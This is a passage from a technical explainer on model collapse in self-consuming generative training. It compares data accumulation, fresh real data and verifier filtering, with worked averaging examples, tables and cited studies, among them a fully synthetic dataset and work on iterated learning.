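*Position* itself predicts that models will lose rare data and some distinct clusters, but treats the amount and speed of that loss as unknown. It also notes that nearly all the work comparing replacement with accumulation concerns average error. A bound on average error is weak evidence that a model has kept rare items.

A model's average score can even improve while its output narrows. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly retrained GPT-2 on WikiText-2 material. Over the first two rounds, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0, while the entropy of the model's predictions fell from 3.48 to 2.64 as they concentrated on fewer continuations. By round 10, perplexity had risen to 208. This run didn't accumulate data, so it shows only that the early stages of a decline may not appear in an average score.

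A count of rare items can also mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on a mix of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share and less characteristic images had replaced them.

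Accumulation protects less well against a biased training procedure, because the $\pi^2/6$ bound assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. Suppose every model produces some rare item 10 per cent less often than the item appears in its training data. Under replacement, the item's share after 100 batches is 0.003 per cent of its original value. Under accumulation, batch $n$ multiplies the item's share of the archive by $1 - 0.1/n$, which leaves 66 per cent of the original share after 100 batches and 41 per cent after 10,000. The share keeps falling towards zero because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no limit.

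The missing glasses in the face experiment may be an example of this, although Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Kernel density estimation is a clearer example. If the bumps have a fixed width, each generated batch is slightly more spread out than the data it was generated from, and Kazdan and colleagues found that the error can then grow without limit even under accumulation, though extremely slowly. They could prevent this by choosing the width more carefully, but no choice of width was enough under replacement.

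## Adding new real data in each generation

Accumulating data preserves the error of the first real sample indefinitely. New real data can correct this error because each batch provides more evidence about the source. Researchers disagree about how much new real data a loop needs, with answers ranging from one real example per round to far more real data than generated data.

### Early results on fixed and fresh data

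*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of training loop. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated data. In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model also trains on the original real data. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on generated data and on new real data collected for that round.

When models were trained only on synthetic data, their output lost quality or variety within about five generations. Keeping the original photographs of faces in the training data only slowed the decline, but adding enough new real data in each generation prevented it.

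In one fresh data experiment, a bell-curve model was fitted in every round to 100 new real points and 900 generated ones. Runs that began with 100 real points settled at the same distance from the true distribution as runs that began with 1,000. A generator of handwritten digits behaved the same way. Unlike accumulation, the fresh data loop therefore behaves like a contraction, a process that reaches the same end point from different starting points.

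Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, were more optimistic about fixed real data. In their loop, each model trains on all the original data plus $\lambda$ generated examples for every real one, all from the newest model. They proved that the loop returns to the best model it could have learned, after a small enough disturbance, if

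$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{c}\right) < \frac12.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real distribution and the closest one the model can represent. The constant $c$ measures how much better the best parameters fit the data than nearby ones do, and $L$ limits how much that difference varies between similar examples. If the model can represent the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the condition requires more than two real examples for every generated one. The first model must also be close to the best one.

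The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. In the experiments, one image generator stayed stable on small photographs of objects and animals even with equal numbers of real and generated pictures. On faces, it was stable when there were fewer than half as many generated pictures as real ones.

Differences between the two teams' set-ups explain part of their disagreement. In Alemohammad and colleagues' face experiment, the pool of generated pictures grew every round while the real set stayed the same size, so the share of real pictures kept falling. Bertrand and colleagues held that share constant. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the digit generator also got worse with fixed real data, even though its pool of generated pictures didn't grow.

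### How new data correct an inherited error

The averaging example shows how the correction works. Suppose each model trains only on the newest batch of $M$ numbers, of which a share $\alpha$ is real and the previous model generated the rest. The real numbers have the right mean, and the generated ones are centred on the previous estimate. If that estimate was off by $E_{n-1}$, the new one is off by

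$$E_n = (1-\alpha)E_{n-1} + e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the new sampling error, with variance $\sigma^2/M$. The inherited error shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha$ every round, so this is a contraction with some noise added. With 10 per cent real data, an initial error falls to a tenth of its size in 22 rounds. With 1 per cent, that takes about 230.

The total error settles where the shrinking balances the new noise. Its variance is then

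$$\frac{\sigma^2/M}{1-(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $M = 100$, the typical error settles near 0.23 when 10 per cent of the data is real and near 0.71 when 1 per cent is. A batch of entirely real numbers would give 0.10. The calculation holds $\sigma$ fixed, so it leaves out any narrowing of the spread.

The generated numbers help here because they carry information from earlier real numbers through the previous estimate. Averaging only the ten real numbers in each batch would give a typical error of 0.32, while the mixture is as accurate as averaging 19 real numbers. In simulations, Alemohammad and colleagues also found that a modest amount of generated data raised the effective number of real examples.

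The benefit can disappear when developers favour typical output, which often looks better. In some of the bell-curve runs, the generated points had only 80 per cent of the model's variance. With 10 per cent real data, and ignoring a small contribution from movements of the mean, the variance $v$ settles where $v = 0.9 \times 0.8\,v + 0.1\,\sigma^2$, or at about 36 per cent of its true value. The loop still converges, but to a distribution that is much too narrow, and larger batches don't help. Increasing the real share to half raises the variance to 83 per cent of its true value.

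### What counts as enough

As with accumulation, much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different standards. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), for example, distinguishes a loop whose error levels off above the first model's error from a loop that doesn't degrade at all. The averaging example gives a different answer under each of four standards.

| Standard | Real data needed |
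|---|---|
| The error doesn't grow without limit | One real number per round |
| The typical error stays below 0.2, with batches of 100 | 14 real numbers per round |
| The error keeps falling as batches get larger | Any fixed share, if the generated numbers have no bias of their own |
| The error keeps falling from round to round | Any fixed share, if the developer also keeps all earlier data and the generated numbers have no bias |

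### One real example per round

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi obtained the smallest requirement for new real data in *Lost in Retraining* (2025). They studied exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss and can be fitted using only a few averages of the data. *Physical Review Letters* published a version of the work in 2026.

They found that maximum likelihood estimation leads to collapse in a closed loop, and that one real example in each round can prevent it. If each round has $m$ real examples and a very large number of generated ones, the long-run probability of the parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

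$$e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far the model with parameters $\theta$ is from the real distribution $q$. The number of generated examples doesn't appear in the formula. For the mean of a bell curve with known spread, the formula gives a variance of $\sigma^2/2m$, so a single real number per round gives a typical error of $0.71\sigma$ whether the model generates a thousand numbers or a million. A larger batch reduces the sampling error but also gives the real number less weight, and the two effects cancel.

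Suppose a parish has two equally common surnames. In a closed loop, one of them would take over for good. Adding one real entry to each new register prevents this but does not keep the shares accurate. According to the formula, the first surname's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. With 100 real entries in each very large register, its share is typically within 3.5 percentage points of the correct 50 per cent.

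Rare surnames do worse. Take one that accounts for a thousandth of the parish, and registers of 1,000 entries. In the long run, the surname is missing from:

- 37 per cent of registers if every entry is real
- about two thirds if 100 entries are real
- about 99 per cent if one entry is real

Even a single real entry per round makes a difference, though, because it can bring a lost surname back.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states that one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but according to the paper, the effect depends on the model and on the source of the outside data. The paper also reports that a prior, meaning an assumption about the parameters made before seeing the data, can sometimes prevent collapse. A prior is outside input too, but it pulls the model towards the assumption, which may be wrong. It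 can also fail to prevent collapse. In a model of random counts, the mean still went to zero under one common prior, while a small amount of outside data prevented this.

King's College London reports a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. The researchers hoped to test larger networks next. In *Lost in Retraining*, an article for the physics institute where Marsili works, Foffano notes that the models the researchers studied differ from realistic neural networks.

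### When more data stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that as little as 1 per cent generated data can cause collapse. By collapse they mean that enlarging the training set no longer improves the model. They also studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and generated data, not a loop, and assumed that the generated data differ from the real data by a fixed amount.

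The same thing happens with an average. If a share $p$ of the numbers comes from a source whose mean is off by $\delta$, the average is off by $p\delta$ however many numbers there are. The squared error therefore can't fall below $p^2\delta^2$, which has the same form as the extra error in their formula for linear regression. With 1 per cent generated data and a mismatch of one standard deviation, the remaining error is 0.01 standard deviations. Sampling error is larger than that until the dataset reaches 10,000 numbers. A "strong" collapse can therefore be a very small error, though it matters to a developer who is paying for more data and expecting continued improvement.

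A fixed mismatch does more damage in a loop. If each model's output is shifted by $b$ from its own estimate, the error settles at $(1-\alpha)b/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of real data. This is $9b$ with 10 per cent real data and $99b$ with 1 per cent.

In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, larger models generally degrade more when the generated data are poor. This trend can reverse once the model has more adjustable parameters than there are training examples, but a larger model still doesn't remove the problem entirely.

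### Keeping everything and adding more

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, combined fresh data with accumulation. In every round, new real data and new generated data join an archive, and the next model trains on all of it without knowing which items are real. If a model trained on $n$ real examples has an error of at most order $n^{-p}$, they proved that after $t$ rounds the loop's error is at most of order

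$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)},$$

with an extra factor of $\log t$ when $p$ and $\alpha$ are equal. For an average, $p = 1/2$. If real data make up at least half of each new batch, the loop therefore improves about as fast as one with only real data. With a smaller share, the real data set the pace.

The averaging example shows where the exponent comes from. The newest batch makes up only $1/n$ of the archive, so its real numbers correct a fraction $\alpha/n$ of the inherited error:

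$$E_n = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{n}\right)E_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

Over many rounds, these factors multiply to shrink the initial error roughly in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. The table gives the typical error with $\sigma = 1$, batches of 100 and an entirely real first batch.

| Real share of each later batch | Newest batch only, long run | Everything kept, 100 rounds | Everything kept, 10,000 rounds |
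|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows without limit | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The error in the last two columns eventually goes to zero for any fixed real share, but this can take a very long time. With 10 per cent real data, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that, unlike in theories of the long run, practical training stops after a limited number of rounds and has a fixed budget of real data.

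Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with strong model collapse because Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch between generated and real data constant, while in Wang and colleagues' loop it shrinks as each new generator improves on the last. That improvement depends on their assumption that the training method would eventually learn any distribution in a broad class if it had enough data from it. The assumption fails for a generator that always favours typical output. In the averaging example, a constant shift $b$ still leaves an error of $9b$ with 10 per cent real data, even if the developer keeps all the data.

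The real data can also be biased. Wang and colleagues show that if every real batch has the same bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution. If developers correct their sampling so that the bias fades over time, the loop can still converge to the true distribution.

### Counting errors across many outcomes

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier work underestimated the need for human data because it measured distance badly. An analysis by two members of the same team had used Euclidean (straight-line) distance between lists of probabilities. Suppose one model uses only the first half of a 50,000-word vocabulary and another uses only the second half, each giving its words equal probability. The models have no words in common, yet the Euclidean distance between them is less than 0.01 because every probability is tiny.

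The Fisher–Rao distance avoids this problem. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, it is

$$d(p,q) = \arccos\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}\right).$$

For the two models it equals $\pi/2$, the largest possible value, however many words there are.

To keep the error of order $1/n$ with $n$ possible outcomes, the ratio of human to generated data must grow in proportion to $n$ under the Euclidean analysis, but slightly faster than $n^{5/2}$ under the new one. With ten times as many outcomes, the ratio would therefore have to be at least 316 times as high, instead of ten times. Taken literally, this requirement would mean that a language model's training set could contain almost no generated data.

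The theorem shows that this much human data is enough, but it doesn't show that a loop with less will fail. It also allows the training error on every outcome to reach a fixed limit, even for extremely rare outcomes, where an error that large could be thousands of times the true probability. Much of the human data is required to guard against this worst case. In the parish register, though, sampling errors are much smaller for rare surnames than for common ones. Marchi and colleagues' point about distance still applies, since a bound on Euclidean error may constrain the tail very little.

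### Returning a thermometer to melting ice

Thermometer users had a similar problem with drift. The glass bulb of a new mercury thermometer keeps shrinking slowly for years, which pushes the mercury up the tube and makes the readings too high. James Joule repeatedly put one of his thermometers in melting ice from 1844 onwards. By 1867 the reading had risen by about 0.9 °F, with more than half of the rise in the first four years.

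Putting the thermometer back in melting ice and subtracting the change in its ice reading from later readings corrects the drift. Comparing it with another thermometer of the same age and glass might not reveal the drift, since both could rise together. Old readings alone aren't enough either. Joule's 1844 reading was useful in 1867 only because he could compare it with a new reading in new ice.

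Calibrating a thermometer in melting ice removes the whole offset at once, while a batch with 10 per cent real data removes a tenth of the inherited error. But ice checks only one point on the scale, so errors elsewhere remain. Similarly, fresh news articles may keep a language model's news writing accurate without restoring a dialect it has lost. Biased real data causes the same problem as salty ice, which melts at a lower temperature and, if used every time, would consistently put the zero in the wrong place.

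### Recognising real data

Wang and colleagues consider generated text so hard to identify reliably that simply filtering it out of training data is unlikely to be practical. The problem arises with images, too, as Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several earlier generators in LAION-5B, a collection of web images that developers have used to train models such as Stable Diffusion.

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that a fresh data loop can work without labels marking which data is real, but labels would help a lot. In the averaging example with 10 per cent real data, keeping everything for 10,000 rounds gives a typical error of 0.06, while averaging only the real numbers would give an error of 0.003. Without labels, a developer also doesn't know $\alpha$, and so can't tell which row of the table applies.

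Even an imperfect detector of generated text could raise the share of real data considerably. If a tenth of a collection is human writing, and a detector rejects 90 per cent of the generated text and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the human text, half of what remains is human. But if the human text it rejects is mostly formulaic prose or the work of people writing in a second language, the remaining human text is a biased sample, and the loop will converge to that bias.

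Better generators make detection harder, but each generated item also does less harm because it is closer to the real distribution. The exception is the tail of the distribution, where rare kinds of text can still disappear. Detectors can miss this loss because they check one text at a time, and every text in a collection could pass as human even if the collection had lost a dialect.

Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a generator adds to its output, would make some generated data easier to find. They work only if the developer adds them, and Alemohammad and colleagues warn that repeated training could amplify the patterns.

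Developers can also judge data by where it came from rather than how it looks. Text written before generative models became common is almost certainly human, but its supply is fixed and it contains nothing about later events. Recorded conversations and instrument readings can provide new data of known origin if someone documents how they were collected.

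## Filtering generated data with a separate check

A developer who can't tell human text from generated text can still check whether each item is good enough to train on. A model generates many outputs, a verifier (a program, a person or another model) accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on the accepted ones. Successive models can improve without new real data because each decision to accept or reject adds information that the generator didn't have.

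### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of 2,021 by hand takes a lot of trial division, but confirming that 43 × 47 is the answer takes one multiplication. Finding a proof may take years, but once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. A short program can also test sorting software by checking that each list comes out in order with nothing missing.

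These checks offer different guarantees. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof of the stated theorem, but it can't verify that the theorem is the one the mathematician meant. Program tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

A check that takes little compute can make a weak generator useful. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one correct solution. The check selects the correct solutions, and the next model trains on them even though its predecessor rarely produced them.

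Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much good material a model's output can contain. They used 200,000 examples to train a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (five numbers that characterise each matrix). They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true values.

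When the model gave a single answer, it was correct for 20.2 per cent of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4 per cent of matrices. But the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2 per cent, so its probabilities did not help to identify the correct answers.

### How good the verifier must be

Feng and colleagues also worked out how many mistakes a verifier can make. Suppose a model sorts items into two classes and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The verifier keeps a share $\phi$ of the correct labels and a share $\psi$ of the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the survivors if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

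$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

They proved that, with unlimited data from a broad family of distributions, the next model matches the best possible classifier if $p$ is below $p_*$ and learns the exact opposite if $p$ is above it. For example, suppose 60 per cent of the labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90 per cent of the correct labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Then $p_*$ is 0.75 and two thirds of the labels it keeps are correct, so the next model still matches the best possible classifier.

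The eigenvalue experiment had a similar but less abrupt threshold. Without a verifier, a new model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator that produced them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Imperfect verifiers that kept every correct answer began to help at a $p_*$ of about 0.65, when they let through about 54 per cent of the wrong answers and only about a third of the surviving answers were correct. Correct answers may not need a majority here because eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways, whereas each example in a two-class problem has only one possible wrong label.

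The perfect verifier compared each answer with the true eigenvalues, so the experiment shows what selection can achieve but doesn't show that checking the answers took less work than doing the task.

The same issue affects their experiment on news summaries. They trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries. They then used it to summarise all the articles and tried several ways of selecting summaries for the next round of training. The best method kept the generated summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. Training on the top eighth gave a better model than training on the full set of professional summaries. But this method compared the generated summaries with all 307,000 professional ones, so the selection depended on a great deal of human work.

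A model that is better at a task is not necessarily better at checking another model's attempts at it. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 3, a newer model that wrote better summaries than the generator, to select generated summaries for training, it did about as well as random selection. Using the generator itself to select them worked better, and the model trained on that selection outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that the generator selected summaries that were easy to learn from, and point out that the additional articles also added new information.

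More data can make a weak verifier less useful, because extra examples don't remove the verifier's consistent mistakes. In one simulation, about 10,000 examples selected by a weak verifier gave better results than a larger number did.

### Where repeated filtering settles

Those experiments covered a single round of filtering. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds, using linear regression. Their verifier accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the prediction of a reference model with parameters $\theta_c$, which may differ from the true parameters. If $\theta_k$ is the estimate after $k$ rounds, they proved that for some $\rho$ below 1

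$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}.$$

The noise disappears in the long run if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The update is a contraction whose fixed point is $\theta_c$, the verifier's reference, even if that differs from the true value. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate towards any particular value.

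The averaging example shows the consequences. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the first model's estimate is −0.40. Each model generates numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier accepts those within 2 of its own centre, which is 0.3 too high. The next estimate is the average of the accepted numbers. With enough numbers per round to make sampling error negligible, the estimates are:

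| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The loop improves for three rounds, then passes the correct answer and settles 0.3 too high. With a stricter verifier that accepts only numbers within 1 of its centre, the loop reaches 0.28 in three rounds but settles at the same value. Yi and colleagues also found that strictness changes how fast the loop settles but not where it settles. Stopping at round 3 would be ideal, but the developer would need other evidence about the true mean to know that.

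Whether a biased verifier helps in the long run depends on how accurate the first model was. An estimate from four real numbers has a typical error of 0.5, so settling at an error of 0.3 is usually an improvement. With 100 real numbers the typical error is only 0.1, and the same verifier usually makes the estimate worse.

Yi and colleagues found the same pattern of early gains in a generator of handwritten digits. It started from 500 real images, and in each round a separate network selected the most realistic tenth of its output for each digit. They scored the images by how much their statistics differed from those of real images, so lower scores are better. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images.

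The network that picked the images had trained on those 60,000 real images, so filtering gave the generator much of the information in them, though less than training on them directly would have. Networks trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest networks the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance in mathematical reasoning also rose and then fell when developers trained on the same amount of filtered data each round. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier improvement, though performance still fell after very extensive training.

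Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, trained a filter to make each round a contraction. The filter pulls the estimate towards an average of samples that a person or program has labelled as good, so the outside information comes from those labels. If the labels favour one kind of sample, the loop will converge to that bias. Han and colleagues say the filter works even when the sample size stays constant, but their proof assumes that the sampling noise shrinks to zero, which normally requires growing samples.

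A check also has to stay independent of the loop. When Zhang and Chen replaced the real labels in a set of gene measurements with labels from earlier models, three methods for choosing which measurements to keep all drifted along with the labels.

### How filtering narrows the output

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so verifiers often judge quality by preference. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Datasets such as JourneyDB contain pictures that users have chosen this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on outputs selected like this.

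They give every picture $x$ a score $r(x)$, and assume that users choose it with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If users choose from a large number of candidates, the distribution in the next round is

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}.$$

Small preferences therefore compound. Suppose two styles are equally common and users prefer one to the other 52.5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in the score. After 50 rounds, the preferred style is $e^5$, or about 148, times as common as the other and makes up 99.3 per cent of the output. Choosing from fewer candidates slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

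Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average score approaches the maximum while the variation in scores disappears. They illustrated this with a generator trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier rated as likely to be aeroplanes. The output became almost entirely aeroplanes. In another run, they favoured pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever they showed. Some kinds of object still displaced others because the classifier labelled them with higher confidence.

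Mixing in real photographs kept the ten kinds roughly equal while the average score still rose. However, when users choose from four pictures, the output is guaranteed to stay near the real distribution only if there are more than three real pictures for every chosen one.

The people whose preferences filter the data can also act maliciously or change their tastes over time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect the loop from people who deliberately chose bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studied users whose tastes change in response to what the model shows them. This makes the verifier part of the loop, so users' preferences can drift in addition to the outputs losing variety.

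A check on correctness seems safer, since it treats every correct answer alike. Ferbach and colleagues' result implies that, with unlimited samples, correct answers would keep their relative shares. Real samples are limited, though. In the parish register, a verifier that accepts only genuine surnames would catch every misspelling, but rare surnames would still disappear by chance. The verifier would accept a register containing a thousand Smiths, because it checks each entry separately and can't detect that a name is missing. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that an unusual method of proof has vanished from the training data.

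Filtering can speed up model collapse when the verifier compares outputs with an unrepresentative sample. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) discusses hospitals and banks, which can't share their records and therefore check generated data against their own. A hospital that sees few cases of a rare disease may reject realistic generated cases because they look unlike its usual patients.

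A verifier that always keeps the outputs nearest some target provably shrinks the variety of the training data to zero, even when the developer accumulates all the data. Suppose each model generates numbers from a bell curve and the verifier keeps the half nearest the centre. The kept numbers have only 14 per cent of the variance of the full output. Batch $n$ then multiplies the variance of the accumulated data by about $1 - 0.857/n$. After 100 batches, the accumulated data has about 2 per cent of its original variance, compared with about 98 per cent without the filter.

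Qiao and colleagues then tested several standard filters on image generators over ten rounds, using reference collections with an uneven mix of objects. The scores measure distance from real images, so lower is better.

| Selection method | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (STL-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Nearest to cluster centres | 102 | 89 | 87 |
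| Nearest to the average real image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the spread of real images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Combined references from ten parties | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On both sets of photographs, two of the three standard filters did worse than picking at random. All three helped with faces, probably because even an uneven collection of faces shows what faces generally look like. The last row shows one of the remedies that Qiao and colleagues propose, in which ten parties jointly score the generated images without sharing their raw data. It works because the parties' combined reference data covers more of the real distribution, although a bias shared by most parties would remain.

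Filters can also miss properties they don't test. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on these data acquired the same preference, even though the researchers had filtered the data for proper formatting. This happened only when both models came from the same original model.

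### A fully synthetic training recipe

Developers now use generated data on a large scale. In *It's All Training* (September 2026), the AI company Pleias and researchers at several universities describe SYNTH, a language-model training set made entirely of generated text. The dataset contains almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages.

The source material was 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, along with some practical material such as recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, first produced examples of questions, answers and other exercises in 81,264 calls. The team used these examples to train smaller models, which then wrote the full dataset.

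The team mainly tried to prevent errors while the answers were being written. The model that wrote an answer was given the relevant Wikipedia passage and a related one. For arithmetic, the team changed the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and had a program recalculate the solutions. Separate models also scored samples of the finished dataset for educational value and other qualities. Those scores assess the dataset as a whole, so they are a weaker check on any one answer than the recalculated arithmetic.

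The team treated variety as a separate problem. Prompting one large model with different instructions had produced a narrow range of questions, so they randomly specified each question's type and difficulty, the kind of person asking it, and several other features. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that the models would learn not to answer everything confidently.

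To test the dataset, the team trained three models with the same design and about 600 million parameters. The models trained on human text were then briefly trained to follow instructions.

| Training data | Multiple-choice questions (22 tests) | Open-ended questions (8 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDF documents | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

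The gap in multiple-choice scores is probably due in large part to format. SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, while both models trained on human text scored about as well as random guessing among four options. Qwen3-0.6B, an established model of similar size, is a harder comparison. The SYNTH model scored 4.7 points lower than Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones, but it was trained on less than a hundredth as much text.

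The models' knowledge was still limited by the source articles. Generating billions of words from a set of articles can teach a model those articles thoroughly, but it doesn't supply facts that they lack. The team asked their largest model about 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. The model declined to answer on 67 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent for subjects in the source material. When it did answer, the share of checkable facts that were correct fell from 82 to 62 per cent. A model trained on web text declined to answer on only 7 per cent of these subjects, and 81 per cent of its checkable facts were still correct.

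SYNTH is therefore not a closed loop, even though it contains only generated text. People wrote the articles, Google had trained Gemini on a great deal of human material, and a program recalculated the arithmetic. The process also ran for only one generation, since the finished models didn't generate training data for later models. *It's All Training* is good evidence that generated text can teach a small model efficiently, but it doesn't test what happens over repeated rounds.

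The most capable models also kept improving while developers made wide use of synthetic data. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on its combined index of benchmarks. This counts against the claim that any substantial use of generated data ruins a model. It doesn't show that a closed loop would work, because developers also use human data and filters, and a benchmark index may barely measure how well a model retains rare material.

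### The verifier compared with a physical theory

Much like the theory that Joule and Thomson used to correct the gas thermometer, a verifier supplies information that the loop could not get from its own results. Errors in the verifier or the theory also carry over into the results, as they did when De Luc assumed in his method that the specific heat of water was constant.

But the errors can differ greatly in size. A wrong rule for the cooling would have shifted Joule and Thomson's corrected reading at 300 °C by only about 0.06 degrees, because the theory affected a small correction. In the averaging example, the verifier's full error of 0.3 passes into the result, because nothing else constrains the estimate.

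Including real data in every round can reduce the final error. If a tenth of the numbers in each round are real and bypass the verifier, the loop settles at an error of about 0.20 instead of 0.30. If half are real, it settles at about 0.06. With real data included, the verifier's strictness affects where the loop settles as well as how fast it gets there. With a tenth real data, the stricter verifier that accepts only numbers within 1 of its centre leaves an error of about 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the less strict one.

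Developers can also test the verifier before they rely on it. Feng and colleagues recommend running it on examples with known answers and calculating $p_*$ from the shares of correct and wrong answers it accepts. In their experiments, $p_*$ closely tracked how well the next model performed. It was low when Llama 3 judged summaries, which the developers could have learned before training.

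## Agreement between models as the only check

A developer can test a verifier only on questions whose answers somebody knows. Where nobody knows the answers, the developer can still compare different models' answers, or one model's repeated attempts at the same question. Regnault came to trust air thermometers because they agreed with each other, and there is no obvious reason why agreement between models wouldn't be enough too.

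### Chains of learners

One reason for doubt comes from research on how languages change. In iterated learning, people learn a language from others who learned it the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where a long chain of such learners ends up.

Each learner in their model starts with a prior, which gives every possible language $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before the learner hears anything. After hearing some examples $d$, the learner revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule,

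$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h),$$

then picks a language at random according to the revised probabilities and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner speaks a language equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. The original examples enter the chain only once, but every learner applies the prior again.

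Suppose there are only two languages, A and B, and the prior gives A a probability of 60 per cent. The languages call for the same response to half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, and each learner hears one example. The formulas then give these chances that a learner speaks A:

| Learners after the first speaker | First speaker used A | First speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
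| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |

Each learner shrinks the gap between the probability of A and 60 per cent to about 0.4 times its previous size. This is a contraction whose fixed point is the prior. Someone who surveyed many old chains would therefore find A in about 60 per cent of them, even if every chain had started with B. That regularity is good evidence about the learners but no evidence about the original language.

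The proof requires all learners to have the same prior and to know how speakers produce examples, including how often speakers make mistakes. It also requires that a chain can move from any language to any other. If A and B had no responses in common and nobody made mistakes, the chain would never leave the first speaker's language.

Learners must also pick languages at random in proportion to their revised probabilities. If they always chose the most probable language instead, A's long-run share in this example would be 95 per cent. Any prior between 50 and 95 per cent in favour of A would produce the same share, so a slight bias can lead to near-unanimity.

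Human learners behave in a similar way. In one laboratory experiment, 288 psychology students formed 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of different widths and learned to predict the height of the vertical bar paired with each one. The experimenters chose the heights for the first student in each chain. In some chains the height rose with the width, and in others it fell, followed a U-shape or was random. Every later student learned from the previous student's test answers, without knowing that the answers came from another student.

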